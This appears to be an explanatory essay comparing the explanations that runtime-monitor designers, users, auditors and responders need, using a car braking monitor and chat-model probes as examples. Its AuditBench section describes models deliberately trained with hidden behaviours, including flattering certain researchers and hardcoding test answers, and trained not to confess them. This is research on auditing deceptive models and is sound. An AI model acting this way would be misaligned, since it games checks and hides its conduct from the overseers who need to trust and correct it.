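# What explanations the designer of a runtime monitor needs, compared with users and auditors

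## What a runtime monitor does, and what counts as an explanation

A runtime monitor checks an AI system while it is in use and raises an alarm or intervenes when a stated condition holds. Engineers add one because tests before release cannot establish how a learned system will behave on every input it later receives. For example, a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images uses millions of numerical parameters fitted to example pictures, rather than a written rule for what a pedestrian looks like, and nobody can test it beforehand on every road, coat and angle of sunlight. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) gives the monitor of such a network two tasks: to detect the network's errors and to keep the whole system in a safe state despite them. Chat assistants also have monitors, but the concern there is often less about model errors than about users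 who want help with something dangerous.

The monitor designer decides what the monitor flags, what it measures and when it alarms. An end user uses the system or lives with its decisions. An auditor judges from outside the design team whether the system, or a safety claim about it, is sound. A responder, which is sometimes another program, decides what to do about an alarm. Each of them may ask for an explanation, meaning any account, in numbers, pictures, rules or words, of why a model behaves as it does. They do not all need the same explanation, and most writing on explainable AI has focused on users or auditors.

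### The parts of a monitor

Every monitor has a condition, a measured signal, a threshold and a response.

The condition defines what counts as wrong, for example "this request is for help with a cyberattack". Ideally, it is a specification, a statement of correct or forbidden behaviour that is precise enough to check.

The signal, also called the trigger feature, is the quantity that the monitor measures. It is rarely the condition itself. In conventional software, a monitor can often read the system's state and compare it directly with the requirement. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception*, explain that this fails for a camera system because nobody can look up at the time whether a person is really standing in the road. The designer therefore needs a stand-in, which can come from a second sensor, physical knowledge about how objects move, a comparison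 with earlier frames, or the network's inner workings. A survey, *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021), sorts monitors in a similar way, by whether they take their signal from the inputs, the outputs or the activations, which are the lists of numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output.

The threshold is the value of the signal at which the alarm goes off. Setting it is a separate decision, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) warns that a good monitor with a poor threshold can still leave the system unsafe. The response is what happens next, such as a refusal, a handover to a driver or a message to a human reviewer.

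Two numbers describe how well a monitor separates bad cases from harmless ones. Recall is the share of bad cases that it flags, and some authors instead report the false negative rate, which is one minus the recall. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Neither number means much without the other. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests to a chat model are attacks. A monitor with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 90 of them, but it also flags about 10,000 harmless requests. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the extreme case of a monitor so strict that it raises a warning on every input, which makes the system safe but useless.

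### A car and a chat model

Two monitors will serve as running examples.

The first belongs to SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents the system in unusual detail. When the radar finds an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds, a neural network called the pedestrian detector examines the camera image to determine whether the object is a person. If the detector reports a person, the car brakes.

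Borg and colleagues identify two hazards, both of which can kill. The detector may miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake. It may also report a pedestrian who is not there and make the car brake, which can cause a collision from behind that the driver has almost no chance to prevent. Their monitor addresses the second hazard. The condition it checks for is that the image does not resemble the detector's training data. A second network compresses each image and then tries to rebuild it, and the monitor uses the size of the rebuilding error as its signal because the network rebuilds unfamiliar images badly. If the error exceeds a threshold of 0.004, the system rejects the image and does not brake.

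The monitor runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so it cannot catch pedestrians the detector missed. A false alarm from the monitor can also cause a missed pedestrian, because once the system has rejected an object, it permanently treats it as anomalous. In an earlier description of SMIRK, in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), the same kind of signal instead makes the system stop relying on the detector and ask the driver to take over. A false alarm in that design needlessly demands the driver's attention.

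In the second example, a user asks a chat model for help with a cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for such requests at Google DeepMind. People have labelled example requests as harmful or harmless, and those labels stand in for the condition. The signal is the score of a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property. If the score for a new request passes the threshold, the company can apply a safeguard instead of letting the model continue its answer.

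Cyberattacks are hard to detect because harmful requests closely resemble valuable ones. A network administrator testing her own defences and an intruder planning a break-in may ask nearly the same question in the same vocabulary. Cost also matters. Having a second language model read every request might double the bill if it were as capable as the first, whereas a probe reuses activations that the chat model has to compute anyway. Kramár and colleagues also combine the two in a cascade, where the probe handles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to the second language model.

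### The order of design

A methodical designer works out the four parts in five steps, and the later sections follow those steps.

1. Specify correct behaviour. For the car this means saying which objects, at what distance, must make it brake. For the chat model it means drawing a line between security work and attack.
2. Find out how the model fails. The result is a failure model, an account of how, and under what conditions, a component goes wrong. Cheng and colleagues list the basic ways for an object detector: it misses an object, reports a ghost, gives an object the wrong class or gets its size wrong.
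3. Choose the signal. It has to be available in time, cheap enough to compute on every input, and different in value when the failure is present or near.
4. Test the signal, above all under distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data the monitor was built on and the data it meets in use.
5. Set the threshold, which fixes how many missed failures the designer accepts in exchange for fewer false alarms.

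In practice, later steps lead designers to revise earlier ones. A test may reveal a kind of failure that nobody had listed, or show that two people read the specification differently. Knowledge about the model could help at every step, but what helps to write a specification may differ from what helps to pick a signal.

### Kinds of explanation

In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and the car industry, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) say that a person understands a system when she can work out how it will behave without running an experiment. An explanation must therefore connect with ideas she already has and be complete enough for her purpose. They take completeness to include both detail and scope, meaning the conditions under which the explanation holds. An explanation can leave out detail she doesn't need, as nobody needs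 general relativity to predict where a thrown ball will land. But a monitor designer needs to know the scope, because a monitor has to work on inputs that no one picked in advance.

Five kinds of explanation will recur.

Attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to an output. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap. If SMIRK's detector reported a pedestrian, the bright area might cover a person's legs and shoulders or a traffic cone beside them, and an engineer would draw different conclusions in each case. One common method estimates how strongly the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In their broad survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that such scores show which inputs matter but not how the network uses them, and that different attribution methods can disagree substantially about the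 same prediction.

Extracted rules are a stand-in for the network that is short enough to read and understand, such as a few if-then statements or a decision tree. An invented example for the car would be "if the sun is low and the person is more than 50 metres away, expect a miss". An engineer can obtain such rules without examining the network's internals. Cheng and colleagues describe a method that treats a trained controller as a black box, runs it in a simulator and uses the runs to learn a decision tree that recognises when the controller has left the conditions it can handle. The tree is both a readable explanation and a working monitor.

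Named internal features can be extracted with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each has a readable meaning. Single neurons make poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In the chat model, one SAE feature might be active on passages about stolen passwords and another on apologies. People or other language models name the features after training by looking at the text on which each is active. Barez and colleagues caution that a sensible-looking name does not prove that the model uses the feature in its later computation.

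Text readouts describe an activation in ordinary sentences instead of a list of features. The leading example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An NLA is a pair of language models, one that turns an activation into text and another that turns the text back into the activation. For a request disguised as homework, a readout might mention an intrusion into a company's network even though the chat model's answer never does.

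A language model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. For the same request, the model might write that the exercise names a real company's server, so it should decline. This is the easiest of the five explanations to obtain and read. But the written reasons may not match the computation that produced the answer, and Barez and colleagues treat this as something to test in each case.

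These accounts also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the car braked just now. A global explanation covers the model's general behaviour, such as the detector being unreliable in low sun. Heatmaps, text readouts and written reasoning are local, while an extracted decision tree is global. An SAE provides both, since its full set of features describes the model and the few active on one request describe that request. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, a guidance page from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, assigns local explanations to end users and mainly global ones to developers, who have to predict when the model will behave badly. The monitor designer's needs are like the developers'. Although a monitor judges one input at a time, its designer must choose the signal and the threshold before any of those inputs arrive. A collection of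 heatmaps may suggest a general pattern, but it does not establish one.

### Predicting a failure without explaining it

A monitor needs a signal that predicts the failure. Such a signal need not explain anything.

SMIRK's monitor, for example, rebuilds images with a network that is separate from the pedestrian detector and doesn't use the detector's activations. A large reconstruction error indicates that the image is unusual, so the detector's report deserves less trust. The error doesn't show what the detector took for a person, or why.

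The probe on the chat model is a subtler case because it does read the model's activations, which makes it look more like insight into the model. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the basic method, which is to train a classifier to predict some property from a model's internal representations. If the classifier succeeds, the representations contain information about that property, but we still don't know why the information is there or whether the model uses it. This is a serious gap for a scientist trying to understand the model. Barez and colleagues argue that it matters much less for a safety filter, which has to detect the danger but doesn't have to discover the mechanism behind it.

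An explanation can also be correct without helping the monitor designer. An investigator might establish exactly why the detector missed a particular child, and the cause might be a combination of pose and shadow that no sensor on the car can measure in time. That explanation would be valuable to whoever retrains the detector, but it would give the monitor designer nothing to measure.

Explanations can still help designers, because a signal that predicts failures in the test data may do so for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. Delseny and colleagues recall a well-known image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A probe can make the same kind of mistake. If most of the harmful examples in its training set contain the names of hacking tools, it may learn to respond to the names. It would then flag an administrator who uses those tools every day and miss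 an intruder who describes the same steps in plain language. An explanation that exposed this shortcut before release would be useful even if it never became part of the monitor. But a few hundred test requests from working administrators might also expose it with less effort, so designers have to compare any explanation method with that kind of testing.

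## What users, auditors and monitor designers each need to know

Suppose a car like the one described earlier brakes hard for a traffic cone. The driver wants to know whether to trust the car on the way home. A safety inspector wants to know whether the manufacturer was right to claim that such mistakes are rare. A fleet engineer who has received an alert must decide whether to take the car off the road. The monitor designer wants to know what the system could have measured before braking to tell the cone from a person. A heatmap with a bright patch over the cone might help all four, but it would not fully answer any of their questions.

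| Audience | Question | Decision it serves | Explanation that fits | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End user | Why did I get this result, and what should I do now? | Whether to accept, question or act on one result | A few plain sentences on the result, its reliability and the next step | The person relies on the system when it is right and notices when it is wrong |
| Auditor | Does the system, or a claim about it, hold up? | Whether to approve, restrict or reject the system | Evidence that an outsider can check, including examples of bad behaviour | The auditor finds real defects and does not report imaginary ones |
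| Monitor designer | When does the model fail, and what measurable quantity changes when it does? | What to flag, what to measure and when to alarm | A global account of the failure conditions, tied to a signal | Recall, false positive rate and running cost on new data |
| Responder | What has gone wrong, and how urgent is it? | Whether to dismiss the alarm, intervene or call for help | The type and severity of the problem, the evidence and a recommended action | The right action, in time |

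An explanation can pass one of the tests in the last column and fail another, so evidence that a method works for one audience does not show that it works for the others.

### End users

Researchers often test explanations by asking users what they thought of them. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman et al., 2018) proposed a widely used explanation satisfaction scale, on which people rate how far they agree that an explanation was satisfying, had enough detail and helped them understand the system, among other statements. Related scales measure trust. Such ratings can reveal that nobody understands an explanation, but they don't show whether it helps people make better decisions, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer might score very well.

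A better test is whether an explanation helps people catch the model's errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The models differed in how many features they used, and some participants saw how the model combined them while others saw only its prediction. Participants who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, probably because they had too much information to take in.

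This result is a reason not to rely on users as a safety check merely because they can see how the model works. If the designer of the braking car planned to have drivers catch false alarms by looking at heatmaps, she would need to test whether they do. The participants were lay people working with simple models, so the result does not imply that an engineer would do better without seeing inside a network.

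Users also depend on whoever writes their explanations, usually a developer. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, studied how well developers do this. They asked 194 graduate students, most with some experience in data science or software engineering, to explain a hypothetical device that examines photographs of the eye. It grades diabetic retinopathy, which can blind people with diabetes, on a scale from 0 to 4. Nurses or volunteers would operate the device in mobile clinics and patients' homes. Each student had about eight hours to write a general account of the system and an explanation of a single diagnosis.

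In the first experiment, 124 students received a policy on what their explanations should contain. The policy was either one sentence or a detailed list, with or without a stated purpose, and the students judged their own compliance. The wording made little difference. In the second experiment, 70 students received the detailed list, and graders marked them on whether they followed it.

Students mostly used ready-made software tools. In the first experiment, 98% of the explanations of a single diagnosis highlighted parts of the eye image. Almost half of these explanations included highlighted images with no description of what the highlights meant. Nahar and colleagues judged that 88% of all the solutions would probably be incomprehensible to someone without machine learning expertise. Stricter marking led more students to mention the device's limits and ways to report harm but did not make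 the language much clearer. Only four explanations of a diagnosis met the required eighth-grade reading level.

One of the better explanations told the patient that her scan showed a serious condition that could lead to blindness, and that she should see an eye specialist urgently. Nahar and colleagues think that even the good explanations contained more than clinicians would want. By the norms of clinical communication, a patient needs the result, the personal data behind it, the next step and someone to contact with questions, but not an account of how the network weighed the pixels.

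The researchers judged these explanations themselves and did not test them on nurses or patients. The students also had no clinicians to consult, whereas a company's team might. Still, the failures are too common for these limits to account for all of them.

Some of the material that did not help users would have helped a monitor designer. About a fifth of the students in the first experiment broke down the model's accuracy by age, gender or disease severity. A nurse can't do much with these figures unless someone tells her which patients' results to double-check. A monitor designer could start from them, because they show which groups of patients the model is less accurate for.

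### Who has used explanations so far

Developers have long been the main users of explanation methods. Bhatt and colleagues (2020) described this early on in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, based on 50 interviews in fields such as finance, insurance and content moderation. Machine learning experts increasingly used explanations to trace errors and debug their models, while other groups gained nothing from them, according to a summary of the interviews in *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross and colleagues, 2023).

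Decker and colleagues then conducted 36 interviews, mainly about manufacturing industries. They spoke to people at Siemens, startups, technical associations and research institutes, and data scientists were the largest group. Those who favoured explanation methods already used them extensively to debug models and look for the causes of particular errors. They named heatmap methods and LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour on similar inputs. Others doubted that such methods would work on complex models, and some data scientists still relied only on performance figures and black-box tests, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs.

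The data scientists agreed that explanations helped them judge whether a model had learned a meaningful relationship. But explanations often did not help them decide whether the model was ready for use, which depends partly on how it will behave on unfamiliar data. Monitor designers also need to know how a model will behave on such data, and explanation methods did not provide this even for data scientists, the audience they served best.

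Both sets of interviews predate the current monitors for language models, so they are better evidence about engineers' habits than about what the newest methods can do.

### Auditors

Practitioners interviewed by Decker and colleagues disagreed about how much explanation an auditor needs. Some thought that a certification authority should test a system on a hidden dataset and need not understand how it works. Others expected authorities to require that developers understand their models in depth, or to examine the models using explanation methods. Interviewees saw explanations as useful for finding errors and supporting safety audits, but not sufficient to establish a safety claim.

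The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) has suggested questions that aviation authorities could put to companies that want to use AI. The authorities could ask how a company selected its data, whether its tests covered abnormal conditions and rare cases, and what risk the system introduces. They could also ask how the company will detect worsening performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour once the system is in service. That last question makes the monitor part of what the auditor judges, so its designer must be able to justify the signal and threshold to an outsider as well as make them work.

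Auditors of language models may also not know what kind of defect to look for. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured which tools help in that situation in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess to their hidden behaviour.

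The auditor in these tests was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most set-ups it also had one other tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most successful tool raised this to 58.0%. It used an additional language model to write varied text openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, without the usual chat format. This tool is black-box, since it uses only the investigated model's inputs and outputs. Letting the auditor write the openings itself brought no improvement, partly because in many runs it never did so.

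White-box tools, which read or alter activations, did worse than the best black-box tools. They helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, where five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with direct penalties for confessing, the auditor's success rate with the same tools was between three and four percentage points lower than with chat alone.

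Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit overall but helped a lot in one case. A group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a user brought up specific legislation. With chat alone, the auditor discovered this in one run out of 16. With an SAE, it succeeded in eight, after seeing active features related to AI governance and criticism of government and then asking about AI policy. Two black-box tools did better, with 15 each.

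Clearly relevant evidence did not always lead the auditor to a discovery. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers the tests expected. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool reveals relevant evidence but does not make the auditor more successful.

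The main results come from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, to which the researchers deliberately added hidden behaviours. Such behaviours may leave clearer traces inside a model than ones that emerge by accident. A more capable auditor might also make better use of the white-box tools.

The ranking of tools may be quite different for monitors than for audits. An auditor can investigate one model at length and has to identify a behaviour only once, whereas a monitor must check every request for a known behaviour, using little compute and raising few false alarms. Having the model continue plain text may reveal what it learned in training, but it gives the monitor designer nothing to measure while a user waits for an answer. A probe needs labelled examples, so it is poorly suited to finding a behaviour that nobody has thought of, but it may detect the behaviour with little compute once an auditor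 has identified it. Results from the auditing game in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders may also not carry over to monitors.

### Monitor designers

Research on what monitor designers find difficult is scarcer. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten practitioners for 60 to 90 minutes each. The study drew on five companies, which worked on telecommunication networks, cars, automated driving, industrial cameras and efficient deep learning for connected devices. The interviewees included developers, a requirements engineer, a functional safety manager and two academic researchers with earlier industry experience. Heyn and colleagues extracted 77 statements about specifying monitors and sorted them into five groups of problems.

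The group closest to explanation concerned failure models. In conventional software, an engineer can trace how a fault in one component spreads to others and causes a failure. To do this, she has to divide the system into parts and work out how each can go wrong. Four interviewees said they could see a machine learning model only as a black box, with no access to its inner states. They therefore did not know how it fails and could not write a failure model. One engineer working on automated driving said that when the system misbehaved, his team could not tell whether it had misclassified an object, planned badly or carried out a good plan wrongly.

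The same engineer gave a commercial reason for this: "we have a supplier and they don't want to tell us". A designer who is not allowed to see a model's activations cannot use explanation methods that read them. This problem also occurs outside the car industry. A company that builds a product on another company's language model may receive only the text of the answers, in which case it cannot train a probe on the model.

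Five interviewees had trouble defining the metrics that a monitor should check. Many models attach a confidence score to each output, and a monitor could raise an alarm when the score is low, but the interviewees did not know how the score related to correct behaviour. The functional safety manager asked, "We say confidence, that's really important. But what can actually go wrong here?"

Suppose that a pedestrian detector often reports a person with a confidence of 0.9, and that 95% of these reports are correct by day but only 70% at dusk. A monitor that raises an alarm when confidence falls below 0.8 would accept them all. To improve the monitor, its designer needs to know that a score of 0.9 is less reliable at dusk, and needs a measurable quantity, such as image brightness, to tell the two conditions apart. A heatmap for each report would not provide either piece of information.

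Three other groups of problems had less to do with understanding the model:

- Monitors use memory and computing time, both of which are scarce in a car, and they can make the system miss its deadlines. One interviewee also complained that a monitor acting as a second opinion reduces the number of correct detections that get through.
- A monitor can help collect new training data from unusual situations, but companies had no good measure of variety, so they did not know which situations were missing.
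- Safety standards offered little guidance. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers random failures in hardware but has no equivalent for software that is right only most of the time. Companies therefore tended to place the whole burden of safety on the monitor, and one interviewee objected that the model and the monitor should share it.

Heyn and colleagues make four recommendations. Companies should avoid restrictive protection of intellectual property, so that engineers can see the inner states of the models they monitor. They should relate confidence scores to clearly defined measures of actual performance. They should replace habitual ways of selecting data with a systematic process that links the data to the system's requirements. Finally, they should divide the safety requirements between the model and the monitor, which might allow the monitor to be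 smaller, faster and less restrictive.

Interviews with ten people cannot show how common these problems are. The researchers relied on contacts at the companies to suggest interviewees, and many of the most striking remarks came from the same engineer. They inferred which problems cause which others from the wording of the interviews, and did not test whether the recommendations work. The interviews provide a good list of obstacles but don't establish how much removing any one would help.

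The first recommendation calls for particular caution. Access to a network's inner states would remove one obstacle, but an engineer who can read millions of activations still doesn't have a failure model. Access also isn't always necessary. Someone who tests a detector under many combinations of distance, weather and light can learn that it misses distant people in low sun without looking inside the network. This is a limited failure model because it shows when the detector fails but not why, though it may be enough for choosing a signal. A designer needs the inner states more when the outside conditions look the same in good and bad cases, as when an administrator and an intruder ask nearly the same question.

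### Responders

The people Decker and colleagues interviewed disagreed about who should act on a monitor's alarm. Some named automation engineers, service technicians or operators, who would need training and well-designed displays. Others thought that only data scientists knew enough to do it, or that the work would require a whole team.

Responders wanted more practical explanations than developers did. They wanted to know what type of error had occurred, how serious and urgent it was, what had caused it and what to do about it. They also wanted to know what would happen if they did nothing, how certain the system was and which features mattered. They wanted to be able to look into the details when they had time and, after a breakdown, to get advice on how to adjust the model.

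This is a long list for a monitor to supply, and SMIRK's reconstruction error and a probe's score cover very little of it. The items are what people said they wanted, and Decker and colleagues did not test whether any of them leads to better decisions.

How much explanation a responder can use depends on how much time they have. In the version of SMIRK that asks the driver to take over, explaining the network's reasoning would only delay her. She needs to know immediately that she must control the car. A person reviewing flagged chats has more time, and a short explanation could speed up the review. In the earlier example of a million requests, the monitor flags about 10,090. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each, the team needs about 336 hours to find 90 attacks. If a sentence about the suspicious passage cuts this to 30 seconds, the team needs about 84 hours.

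The saving is worthwhile only if reviewers still recognise the attacks. A fluent but mistaken explanation could make them dismiss a real attack more quickly. The designer should therefore measure how often the monitor and reviewer together make errors, with and without the explanation. This may also affect her choice of signal, since a slightly less accurate signal with checkable evidence could lead to better decisions than a more accurate score that nobody can interpret.

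### Where the roles overlap

The four audiences are roles, and one person may hold several. In a small company, the same engineer may train the model, set the monitor's threshold and respond to its alarms. A driver is an end user who also becomes the responder when the car signals her to take over. An auditor who discovers a new failure may help design a monitor for it.

Official guidance often uses broader groups. A technical specification from ISO/IEC (2025) matches explanation methods to the aims of different stakeholders, such as academia, industry, policy makers and end users. A monitor designer and a responder could both belong to "industry".

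In aviation, EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2, March 2024) makes one main distinction, between operational and development explainability. Operational explainability is for people who work with a system in use, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, and should help them understand its actions, anticipate its behaviour and trust it. Development explainability is for engineers and certification authorities, as well as the maintenance staff and accident investigators who later examine what a system did. EASA groups these people together because they all want a very detailed view of how the system works inside.

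A monitor designer belongs with the engineers and shares several of the purposes that EASA lists for them, including finding the model's boundaries and identifying areas of the input space where it performs poorly. But people who are interested in the inside of a system don't all have the same needs. An accident investigator may have months to explain one event and can use any evidence that survives, whereas a monitor designer can use only what the system can measure in time. The *AuditBench* results give some reason to doubt that an auditor always benefits from a detailed internal view.

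Some methods serve more than one role. Cheng and colleagues describe a decision tree that serves as a monitor, and an auditor could also read it. An SAE feature may give an auditor a lead and later become a monitor's signal, but a method that works for one use may not work for the other. An auditor needs the feature to lead to a useful question, so it does little harm if the feature is also active on some unrelated text. In a monitor, each of those texts might cause a false alarm.

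The distinction between roles is most useful when one person holds several of them. If an engineer finds a heatmap convincing, the heatmap has passed a test meant for users, but she may mistake this for evidence that the model is safe to deploy or easy to monitor. She is less likely to make that mistake if she has written down beforehand what recall and false positive rate the monitor must reach.

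EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper in June and accepted comments until 12 August. According to a blog post about the draft, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), it keeps EASA's division between operational and development explainability. The draft also extends to advanced automation, where the human may be far away or absent. For some of these systems, the post describes an independent "operational oversight system" that would replace a human supervisor. This system would need a value it can act on immediately, rather than a reassuring sentence or a heatmap, and the engineers would need to know beforehand under what conditions that value is reliable.

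## Specifying correct behaviour

A monitor designer has to decide what the monitor should catch before she can choose a signal. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* and concluded that the specification of a learned model has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. Otherwise a model may do what its developers trained it to do but not what they intended.

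Half of the practitioners Heyn and colleagues interviewed had trouble saying what their monitors should check. Designers can derive the conditions to check from physics, domain knowledge, the rest of the system or written rules, none of which requires much knowledge of the model's internals. A more ambitious proposal uses an explanation of the model as the specification.

### A safe envelope for the whole system

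In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches the state of the whole system and a backup controller steps in when the main controller is about to make it unsafe.

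The F-16's monitor had to predict where the aircraft was heading and how late it could still pull up. It did not need to detect that the pilot was unconscious. The main controller could equally be a neural network, and engineers could retrain or replace it without verifying the monitor again.

The condition itself needs some care. "Do not hit the wall" is too weak, because a car that is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour has not hit it yet but certainly will. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that break no rule now from the smaller set of states in which the system can go on obeying the rule. For a car at distance *d* from a wall, with speed *v* and maximum braking *a*, the second set is

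*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

If a car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and has 25 metres in which to stop, its highest safe speed is √(2 × 8 × 25) = 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The monitor has to brake just before the car reaches this limit and can otherwise let the main controller drive. If the system is too complicated for such a formula, the monitor can repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state and check that the simulated path breaks no rule. These predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach.

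The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the equations, and the monitor must be able to measure the state they refer to. In the emergency braking system described earlier, the radar can measure an object's distance and speed, so the designer can calculate when it will be too late to brake. But the radar cannot distinguish people from other objects, and an envelope that treated every object as a person would make the car brake for traffic cones.

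### Assertions from knowledge of the subject

A designer who cannot measure the truth can still check whether a model's outputs make sense together. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, call such a check a model assertion. It is code that takes the inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns a score for how serious an error appears to be. One of their assertions checks whether a car's camera model and laser scanner model find the same objects, since at least one model must be wrong if they disagree. Another applies to a model that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal for this diagnosis, so the assertion fires if the model changes its classification and then reverts within 30 seconds.

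For the pedestrian detector, a natural rule is that a person should not vanish for one frame and then return. Suppose that the camera takes ten images a second. The designer could write the assertion in three steps:

1. Give each detected person an identity by matching boxes that overlap from one image to the next, and keep the identity for a few images after a box disappears.
2. For each identity, record a 1 for every image in which the detector reports the person and a 0 for every image in which it does not.
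3. Raise an alarm if the record changes more than once within half a second.

A person who steps into view produces the record 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, which changes once and causes no alarm. The record 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 changes twice, so the assertion fires. It also fires for 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, where the detector reported somebody in a single image. These two alarms call for different responses. For 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, the system could fill in the missing box from the images on either side. For 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, it could wait for another image before braking, which adds a tenth of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

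The flicker assertion will raise some false alarms, for example when a person walks behind a lamp post. It will also miss every mistake that the detector makes consistently. If the detector never reports a pedestrian, or reports the same traffic cone as a person in every image, its output doesn't flicker. The assertion also needs a fast enough camera, so Kang and colleagues did not use it on a driving dataset with only two images a second.

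Kang and colleagues checked 50 flagged cases for each assertion and found that the model had made an error in 88% to 100% of them, with 96% for flickering. No assertion took more than 60 lines of code. The model was highly confident about some of these errors, so a monitor that looked for low confidence would have missed them. These percentages measure precision, the share of alarms that are correct. The researchers did not report recall, so their results do not show how many errors the assertions missed.

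Writing the flicker assertion requires knowledge of people and video, but not of the network's inner workings. Knowing how the model tends to go wrong does help. Kang and colleagues thought of the rule after noticing a detector flickering. They also knew that a likely reason was that its developers had trained it on still images and then used it on video.

### Requirements derived from the rest of the system

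The flicker assertion fires whether or not the flicker endangers anyone. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead start from the accident and work back to the outputs that could cause it. They demonstrate this on an experimental system that steers aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its angle to it. A conventional controller then steers the plane straight, left or right. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

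Engineers can model the controller and the plane's movement, but not the network or everything that might appear in front of the camera. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore leave the network out of the analysis and let its estimates take any value. An algorithm finds the states in which the plane breaks a rule, works backwards to find the sequences of estimates that could lead there, and excludes them. The remaining sequences form what they call the weakest assumption, the least restrictive requirement on the estimates that still guarantees safety. This requirement applies to any network used in the system.

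In the simplest version, the plane can be on the left, in the centre or on the right, and it can point left, straight ahead or right. Suppose it starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead, and a bad estimate makes the controller turn right. The plane is now on the right and pointing right. If it goes straight, it will leave the taxiway, and if it turns right again, it will exceed the permitted angle. The monitor therefore aborts unless the next estimate makes the controller turn left. It doesn't need to measure the plane's true position, because the starting point and the commands determine where the plane is in the model.

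The resulting requirement is more lenient than requiring the network to be accurate. When the plane is on the right and pointing right, the network is allowed to report wrongly that the plane is in the centre and pointing right. The controller turns left in either case, so the error does no harm.

The monitor in this version has only 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and plane. In a version where the network has 303 possible outputs, the monitor has 301 states. But the analysis may become unmanageable for more complex systems, and the guarantee assumes that the plane moves as the simplified model predicts.

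The monitor may also stop the plane too often to be practical. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the network on 11,108 images and measured how often it confused one position with another. In one set of measurements, when the plane was on the left, the network placed it in the centre 68% of the time. They then calculated that the probability of the network violating the requirement during a run tended towards 1 as the run became longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The researchers could derive the requirement without knowing anything about the network, but they had to test the network extensively to predict how often the monitor would intervene.

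The same reasoning shows which flickers matter in the braking car. At 50 km/h, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 12 metres to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in 0.9 seconds. If the car starts examining an object four seconds before impact and brakes at the first report of a person, the detector has about three seconds to report a pedestrian once. Missing the person in one image during that time is harmless, but a single report of a person who is not there is dangerous because it makes the car brake.

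### Written rules that generate examples

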